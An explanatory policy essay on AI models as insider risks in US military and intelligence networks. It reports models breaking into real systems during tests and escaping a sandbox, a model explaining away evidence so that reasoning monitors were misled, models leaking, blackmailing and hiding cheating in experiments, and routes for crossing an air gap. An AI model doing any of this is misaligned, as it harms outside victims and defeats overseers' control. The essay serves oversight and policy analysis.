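An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. When researchers replayed the run from earlier points, the model usually carried on, so it was partly luck that it stopped. In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. Anthropic has investigated this case less thoroughly than the others.

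### Mistake or misalignment

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had received false information about their surroundings and, in the company's view, had acted on it reasonably. In September Anthropic revised this view, concluding that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly.

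The evidence for the revision is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of technical output from the incident without the surrounding context, and the copies judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion at only about 1 percent of its steps. At one step it noted that the registry's bot protection looked like the real internet. At the next it wrote that uploading to the real registry would be a real attack and not acceptable, but in the same passage it concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

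Researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged this more often but attacked about as often. It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to continue. A reminder that only named systems were in scope stopped it in 90 percent of replays when given immediately before the next step, but in only 40 percent when given three steps earlier.

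The configuration mistake let the models reach real systems, but does not explain why Mythos 5 continued for so long. However, Anthropic had told the model to hack something, which few office assistants are asked to do. The company found no sign that any of the models pursued a goal beyond the exercise, tried to hide its actions or worked with other agents.

A model with no goal beyond its assigned task can still do harm. Manning, Snowden and Teixeira may have taken no weapons because they had no use for them, but a model can break into a system, or change what is on it, because this looks like a step towards completing its task. Even if the model has no interest in power, the harm depends on the task and on how far the model will go to complete it.

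The first search found six runs with a break-in among 141,006, or one in about 23,500. The rate was very likely higher among runs with an open internet connection, since it is very unlikely that every run had one. A wider search of about 481 million records, many from outside cybersecurity, found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

The incidents went undetected for months. Anthropic found the April ones in late July and the January one in August, and the two victims it had contacted by the end of July had noticed nothing. No one reported Manning for 137 days, which is longer than the delay for the April incidents and shorter than the delay for the January one.

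Anthropic later checked which of its monitors would have caught the break-ins. Its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught them. But monitors that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. Snowden's colleague had made a similar mistake when he accepted the explanation about software patches.

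In a simulated version of one of these exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 percent.

### Cases at other companies and in government tests

OpenAI had disclosed its own incident on 21 July 2026, which prompted Anthropic's search. Several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, according to Anthropic's July account. OpenAI had given the models access only to the test environment.

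The OpenAI case is stronger evidence than Anthropic's four about how well barriers contain AI models, because the OpenAI models defeated a control meant to contain them, while the Claude models used a connection that someone had left open by mistake. The OpenAI test environment must still have had some route to the outside that the flaw could open, and a weapon with no network connection would have no such route.

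Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. As in the other cases, the developers had authorised a test, and the models broke into systems outside it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity exercise. The model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Because the access was deliberate, a mistaken belief that there was no internet cannot explain this case.

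Models have also overstepped in less dramatic ways. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude models that exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access code. Some of the sites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and said the cases it had found had minimal real-world effects. Most of these actions were small intrusions, and none gave a model lasting control of a system.

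In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner gave an account of an NSA test of Mythos on classified systems. Of the cases here, this is the closest to the networks that Manning and Snowden used, but it is also among the hardest to assess, and security experts doubted Warner's account. The NSA would have authorised the access, so even an accurate account would mainly be evidence of what the model can do when an agency asks. It would not show that the model exceeded its permission or would attack such systems without being told to.

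### The contractor's agent on a Pentagon network

In October 2026 WIRED reported, citing unnamed sources, that someone working for the consulting firm Accenture had connected a Pentagon system to a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The system served several intelligence agencies and ran on NIPRNet, the military's internet-connected network for unclassified information. Bot Mutiny's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Pentagon System to Personal Claude Code Account* (2026) summarises WIRED's report.

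The contractor gave the agent their own login credentials so it could write code and start cloud servers. This gave the agent administrative access and let it bypass the security checks of a normal login. It appears to have sent the credentials and a map of the network to an outside website while using the internet for its work. Nobody noticed the agent for two months, according to a Chinese account of WIRED's report, 凤凰网's *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had rated the website high-risk because of a flaw that could let attackers insert instructions into AI coding agents.

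Accenture said the allegations were "thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit", but did not tell WIRED who had investigated them. The Pentagon declined to comment on the state of its systems. Outsiders cannot settle what happened, because the story's sources are unnamed and the investigation is unpublished.

If WIRED's sources are right, information was disclosed as a result. No report suggests that the agent broke into anything or pursued an aim of its own. A contractor gave it access without the authority to do so. The contractor worked for a company whose military client barred its staff from using Claude. Vetting the model would have made no difference, because the Pentagon did not know it was there.

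The system held information that was sensitive but not classified, and WIRED reported no evidence that hackers had reached classified networks. According to 凤凰网, Jake Williams, a former NSA hacker, pointed out that unclassified details can reveal a secret when combined. For example, the location of dangerous materials and the weak points of the building where they are stored might each be unclassified.

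Experts also described how an attacker could cross the air gap. The military tests some software on NIPRNet before installing it on its classified networks. An attacker with the leaked credentials could hide malicious code in a program during testing, and if reviewers missed it, staff would carry it onto the classified network. WIRED did not report that anyone had done this, but it would give the attacker write access to a network that the agent itself had never reached.

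## A model with the same access: speed, breadth and number of copies

The military also puts AI models on its classified networks. In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to deploy their AI there. The agreements cover two of the department's security levels for computer systems: Impact Level 6, for information up to Secret, and Impact Level 7, for information up to Top Secret. In the announcement, the department did not say which files the models may open or whether they may change any.

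### What the models can reach

Anthropic is not among the eight, although the military already used its Claude models on classified networks. The company wanted contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department refused and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That work includes Maven, a Palantir system that the military uses for intelligence and targeting.

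Far more people use GenAI.mil, a separate platform that handled only unclassified work as of April, according to German (2026) in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*. The War Department counted 1.3 million users in the first five months, and by September the platform had more than 2 million in a single week, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, put the number of "power users" at about half a million. These figures show how common AI has become in military offices, but they don't measure how many people give a model classified files.

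It is also unclear how much the models on GenAI.mil can do. The War Department says staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on it. But an official told Vincent, "I can't build agents", and complained that the platform could not work inside an email inbox. These statements could both be true if most "agents" are chat assistants with saved instructions and few tools. Most could then read whatever a user gives them, but little else.

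### "Functionally indistinguishable"

In June 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a policy memo with a co-author from the AI Policy Network. The memo argues that the risk from models inside government is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human insiders (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026).

In their memo, Pistillo and colleagues reduce insider risk to two elements, authorised access and an action that can damage national security. Official definitions include harm done "unwittingly", so the argument does not require a model to have a motive. For the first element, they cite the classified deployments. For the second, they rely mainly on experiments in which models leaked, blackmailed, sabotaged work, tried to copy themselves or lied to their overseers. They acknowledge that a model that misbehaves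 in a staged test may not misbehave in use. The break-ins that AI companies disclosed after the memo appeared make the second element harder to dismiss.

The claim that people and models pose indistinguishable risks is right about a single leaked document, because a list of troop positions does the same damage whether a person or a program sends it to the enemy. But the size of a risk also depends on how often leaks happen, how much each one contains and how long it continues, and the memo does not compare people and models on any of these. The memo also suggests that the risk from models may be higher because agencies have controls for people and few for models, and that difference would make the two risks distinguishable.

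Some controls on people have no obvious counterpart for models. Teixeira is serving 15 years in prison, and the prospect of a similar sentence presumably deters others with the same kind of access. Nobody can imprison a model, and in Anthropic's experiments the threat of replacement made several models behave worse.

Apollo has an interest in the memo's first recommendation, which is more of the adversarial testing that Apollo does, but the recommendation is still sensible. The memo makes a good case that agencies should plan for models as insiders, but it gives no reason to expect models' misconduct to take the same form as Manning's or stay within the same limits.

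### Reading the cables in a day

Manning's software copied about 19,000 cables a day in 2010, so a model would speed up copying only a little, but it could speed up reading far more.

The 251,287 cables contained 261,276,536 words, according to *#cablegate*, an article on Journalism.co.uk. That is about 1,040 words per cable. infoDOCKET's *WikiLeaks releases more cables and introduces public library of US diplomacy* (2013) implies a much lower total. It describes a later release of 700 million words as about five times the size of the earlier one, which would make the earlier one about 140 million words long. That comparison may really be between numbers of documents, since the later release had more than 1.3 million full cables, also about five times as many. The exact count is probably better, but it is worth doing the calculation with both figures.

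Brysbaert (2024) combined 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a common rule of thumb is four tokens for every three English words. The table assumes that one copy of a model reads 10,000 tokens a second and that a person works 2,000 hours a year.

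| Reader | 261 million words | 140 million words |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 9.1 years | 4.9 years |
| One copy of a model | 9.7 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 100 copies sharing the work | 6 minutes | 3 minutes |

At a rounded reading speed of 250 words a minute, the person would need 8.7 years for the longer count. The model's speed is an assumption, but even at a tenth of it, one copy would finish in about four days. Wget took 13 days to download the cables, so a model would have spent much of its time waiting for the network.

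Faster reading would let an insider combine Manning's reach with Teixeira's selectiveness. A model could read the whole collection and pick out the 300 most damaging cables. At average length, they would total about 312,000 words, or roughly two megabytes of plain text, small enough to get past an alarm set to detect bulk transfers.

The model would still have to open a quarter of a million cables to find those 300. That would look unusual in an ordinary user's logs, but not in the logs of a model the agency had installed to search the collection, just as Snowden's job hid his copying.

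Speed also shortens the time available to stop a leak. A daily check of the logs would come too late for a task that takes ten hours, so only a control that blocks an action as it happens would work. But the government did not notice Manning for months or Teixeira for more than a year, so a faster insider would take away time that the government has mostly failed to use.

### Breadth and the need-to-know rule

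An analyst who works on Iraq shouldn't be reading reports about Chinese weapons. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs the AI company Unstructured, told German that "compartmentalization goes out the window" if every analyst's AI assistant knows all of an agency's secrets.

Agencies can prevent this by keeping the secrets outside the model. In the arrangement German describes, the documents stay in a secure library. When the Iraq analyst asks a question, the system searches only the library she is cleared for and passes the relevant extracts to the model, which writes an answer. The model was never trained on classified files about Chinese weapons, so it cannot reveal their contents to her. Unstructured sells part of this arrangement, so Raymond has reason to stress the problem it solves. Still, the design follows the need-to-know rule more closely than a shared network drive does.

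The separation would fail if an agency trained a model on the documents. Training merges everything a model learns into one set of numbers, and nobody can reliably block some users from part of what it learned. German mentions a report that the Pentagon was discussing training models on secret data, and the Apollo memo cites a report that developers had already trained models on some of the department's data. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, called the choice a catch-22 because a model must see enough to do its job but is a danger if it sees too much.

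It would also fail wherever network permissions are already too loose. A model that searches with a user's permissions can find any file the user is allowed to open, including files the user would never have come across. Teixeira had to think of his own search terms, but an assistant with his login could have listed every JWICS document about Ukraine that his account could open.

Finding connections between documents takes longer than reading them. A model can compare two cables directly only if it holds both at once, and every model has a limit on how much text it can hold. If the limit is a million tokens, the model can hold two blocks of half a million tokens at a time. The cables would fill about 700 such blocks, which makes about 243,000 pairs. At the same reading speed, one copy would need about 280 days to go through every pair, and 100 copies would need just under three. In practice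 a model would use notes or a search index, which is much quicker but can miss links that the notes or index don't point to.

The need-to-know rule works partly by keeping any one person from seeing all the pieces of a secret, so a leak is worse when the leaker has broad access. Broad access to information gives little control, except when the information can be used to get into other systems. Passwords and descriptions of security flaws can be used this way, and a model with broad reading access would be good at finding them.

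### The same fault in every seat

*The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the War Department is opening GenAI.mil's versions of ChatGPT and Grok to 3 million military and civilian staff, alongside Google's Gemini. Each of those people has their own character and history, but only three companies supply the models.

Suppose 1,000 analysts each have a one in 1,000 chance of misusing their access this year, independently of one another. On average, one will. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one does, and hardly any chance that more than five do. Now suppose an agency gives the same 1,000 jobs to copies of one model, and the model has a one in 1,000 chance of having a fault that leads every copy to misuse its access. The average is still one case, but the agency would most likely see either none or 1,000.

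A clean record is therefore weaker evidence about copies of a model than about people. If 1,000 people had no cases of misuse, the formula for samples with no incidents would give an upper limit of about 0.3 percent on the rate. But if 1,000 copies share all their faults, they count as a single case, and their clean record barely limits the possible rate.

Copies of a model get different tasks, and a fault may appear only in some tasks, so the copies may not all misbehave together. But a shared trigger, such as a change in the instructions given to every copy, could cause many of them to misbehave within hours. After Manning, the government had two years to improve its controls before Snowden began copying documents. With a model, it might not have time to do that between the first copy misbehaving and the thousandth.

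Using several companies' models reduces this danger. Michael called the Pentagon's former reliance on one model a mistake, though his worry was that the model might fall behind its competitors. Using several models protects less against faults they share, such as the leaking that Anthropic found in all 16 models it tested.

An advantage of copies is that a correction can reach all of them. If investigators find the fault, the developer can retrain the model or the agency can switch it off everywhere, whereas arresting Snowden would not have changed anyone else's behaviour. But switching off a model that people depend on is hard. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic early in 2026, and by September a tenth of the classified work had still not moved. Officials would presumably act faster in an emergency than they did in that contract dispute, but they would lose the work the model did.

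### Deciding what the information means

Montes, the Cuban spy at the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote analysis that other officials relied on. Intelligence agencies are planning to give models part of that work. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April that within a couple of years the agency's analytic software would include AI co-workers to "help draft key judgments" and check drafts against agency standards.

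Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, quotes this remark and argues that such a model would be in an insider's position even if it never leaked anything. Before an analyst starts reading, the model has chosen which reports to include and ranked them. If it chose badly, the analyst would reason from a distorted set of facts without knowing it. Graves compares this to Kim Philby, the Soviet spy who rose to lead British intelligence's work against the Soviet Union. In that post he could steal secrets, and he also helped shape what his service believed about its main enemy.

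Intelligence can be distorted even when no one is disloyal. Before the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, Israeli intelligence had reports that Egypt and Syria were preparing to attack. It discounted them because its analysts shared the assumption that Egypt would not fight until it had gained air superiority. A widely used model could spread a similar mistake to every office that relies on its summaries, including offices that are supposed to check one another.

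Graves may overstate how hidden the problem would be. An analyst can open the original reports, and an agency can test a model in ways it could never have tested Montes. For example, it could give one copy a set of reports about Cuba and another copy the same reports with the country's name changed, then compare the assessments. Graves points out that people can pause, copy and question models, and partly inspect their internal activity. In one case she describes, a tool that translates this activity into text showed that Claude Mythos Preview was considering how to avoid detection while it cheated on a training task. But agencies would have to run such checks routinely, and analysts would need time to read the original reports, which is the time the model is supposed to save.

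The Pentagon is also about to test using AI to decide what counts as secret. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the trial in October, Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. The trial will start small, and if it succeeds, the system will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions, which the rules have reserved for designated officials.

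This would create a new route to disclosure. If the system wrongly marks a secret document as unclassified, anyone can then share it without breaking a rule or setting off an alarm. The Air Force says about 140 million pages of paper are waiting for review, so a system that wrongly released one page in 10,000 would release 14,000 pages by mistake. People make mistakes too, and the Air Force complains of high error rates under the present method, so the system could be an improvement. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told Lawrence that most of the information was probably not very sensitive, but he warned that AI could misclassify material faster and that an adversary might piece together a secret from separately released facts.

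### What holds a model back

A model cannot physically carry data out of a secure facility, so to get information across an air gap it would need a controlled link or a person to carry it. This is the most important limit on disclosure, and neither reading speed nor the number of copies removes it. A model could still ask a user to carry the data out, or mislead one into doing so, and with thousands of users it would need only one to agree. In a test, Claude Opus 4.5 similarly got a junior employee to raise its concerns for it.

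Agencies can also record everything a model reads and writes, including its written reasoning, while no log could show what Manning was thinking when she opened a cable. But logs are only useful if someone looks at them, as her case shows, and written reasoning can mislead monitors, as it did some of Anthropic's.

The secure systems that German describes often delete questions and answers when a session ends, so that secrets do not stay in the model's memory. This makes it harder for a model to carry out a long plan. Snowden collected files for ten months before he left for Hong Kong, and a model that starts each session with no memory of the last could not do that unless it could leave itself notes. The deletion could also destroy evidence, so an agency would have to keep its own records where the model cannot change them.

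A model is also limited by the tools an agency gives it. The official who spoke to Vincent was frustrated that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. Such complaints create pressure to add tools, and officials say they want to. The restrictions on GenAI.mil are therefore likely to be temporary.

Models may also still lack the skill to cause a catastrophe. In March, METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In October it reviewed part of the company's next major risk report. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises that 186-page report. In it, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right,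 but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR was assessing Anthropic's models in general, not the models on military networks, most of which now come from other companies, but its reasoning applies to those too. If limited skill is the main protection, each more capable model weakens it, even if the model's access stays the same. Limited skill also protects against some harms less than others. Models have already broken into companies' systems, and copying out a secret takes less skill than taking over a military system.

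### When influence becomes control

A model that can only read files cannot seize a weapon, no matter how fast it reads or how many copies there are. To do that, it would need write access to an important system, or people who act on what it tells them.

Targeting comes closest to providing both. Pistillo and colleagues cite reports that the military uses systems that include AI to identify and prioritize targets in live operations. A commander who approves a target from such a list gives a genuine order, so it would pass every check for forged orders. Only the commander has command authority, but the protection this gives depends on how carefully people examine the list.

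Suppose an officer has eight hours to review 100 targets proposed by a model. That leaves just under five minutes for each, long enough to read about 1,140 words, or roughly one diplomatic cable. The officer could catch an obvious mistake but could not go through the intelligence behind each proposal. If the model proposed 1,000 targets, the officer would have less than 30 seconds for each, and would be approving the model's choices more than choosing targets. No single approval would amount to seizure, but together they could give the model much of a commander's practical power.

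Speed matters most here, because the faster the model produces proposals, the less time people have to judge each one, unless the military adds reviewers or limits the number of proposals. Copies matter if one draws up the list and another checks it, since both would share any bias. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) cites research suggesting that models acting as military decision-makers tend to escalate rapidly under time pressure. Such a bias could get people killed even if no model sought power.

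Breadth of access adds less to a model's control. A model that can read many offices' files can make a more persuasive case for a target, but that case leads to an attack only if someone accepts it. Limiting what a model can read is therefore a good defence against disclosure, but it does little to stop the model gaining control, because that depends more on its tools and on how much time people have to question its advice.

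### Rules written for people

The government's insider rules mostly assume that an insider is human. *Defining Insider Threats*, by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, says that a government insider can be "a person with access to protected information". The web version of Apollo Research's memo, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, also cites a 2017 defence statute and a Pentagon instruction that refer to "a person", and the rule for contractors, which defines an insider as "personnel". Pistillo and colleagues say that most, but not all, of these frameworks are worded this way, so some may already cover a model.

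The wording determines who has to act. Under the rules, a colleague who sees an airman reading files he does not need must report him. It is less clear what anyone should do if a model keeps retrieving files unrelated to the question. A model may also work through a person's login, as the agent in the Accenture case reportedly did, and the log would then record its actions as that person's.

Recent work on insider-threat guidance still focuses on people. In September 2026, CISA updated its main insider-threat guide for the first time since 2020. The new text covers people who use AI to deceive employees but not AI systems as insiders, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). In June, a House member proposed insider-threat guidance for AI contractors in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026). The guidance was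 aimed at espionage and "other personnel-related security risks", and would have been voluntary.

A Senate bill introduced in October goes further. Under the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, proposed by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, the Pentagon would have 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. According to Vincent, the companies would have to disclose:

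- their security practices and who can reach their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- unauthorised access, theft or sabotage affecting the models or their data
- cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took autonomous actions that nobody had prompted

They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovery, and worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of finding it material. Every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate and complete.

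The last item on the list is the important change, because it would require reports to the Pentagon about a model's own conduct. The bill still seems to be aimed mainly at people. When describing related legislation, Banks has spoken about Chinese nationals working in American AI laboratories, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*.

The deadlines would not help with behaviour that nobody has noticed. Anthropic took months to find its models' break-ins, and a seven-day deadline would have started only then. The bill also makes the developer responsible for reporting, but the developer may be unable to see what its model does on a classified network. Pentagon staff would have to notice the problem there, and Vincent's account of the bill mentions no requirement that they watch for it. Smaller companies that connect models to secret documents could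 fall below the $100 million threshold.

The reporting rules also would not decide which files a model may open, which tools it may use or when it should lose its access. In November lawmakers also proposed safeguards for AI agents in federal use, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Rules for agents could address these questions of access and tool use directly, if Congress passes them and they apply to classified systems.
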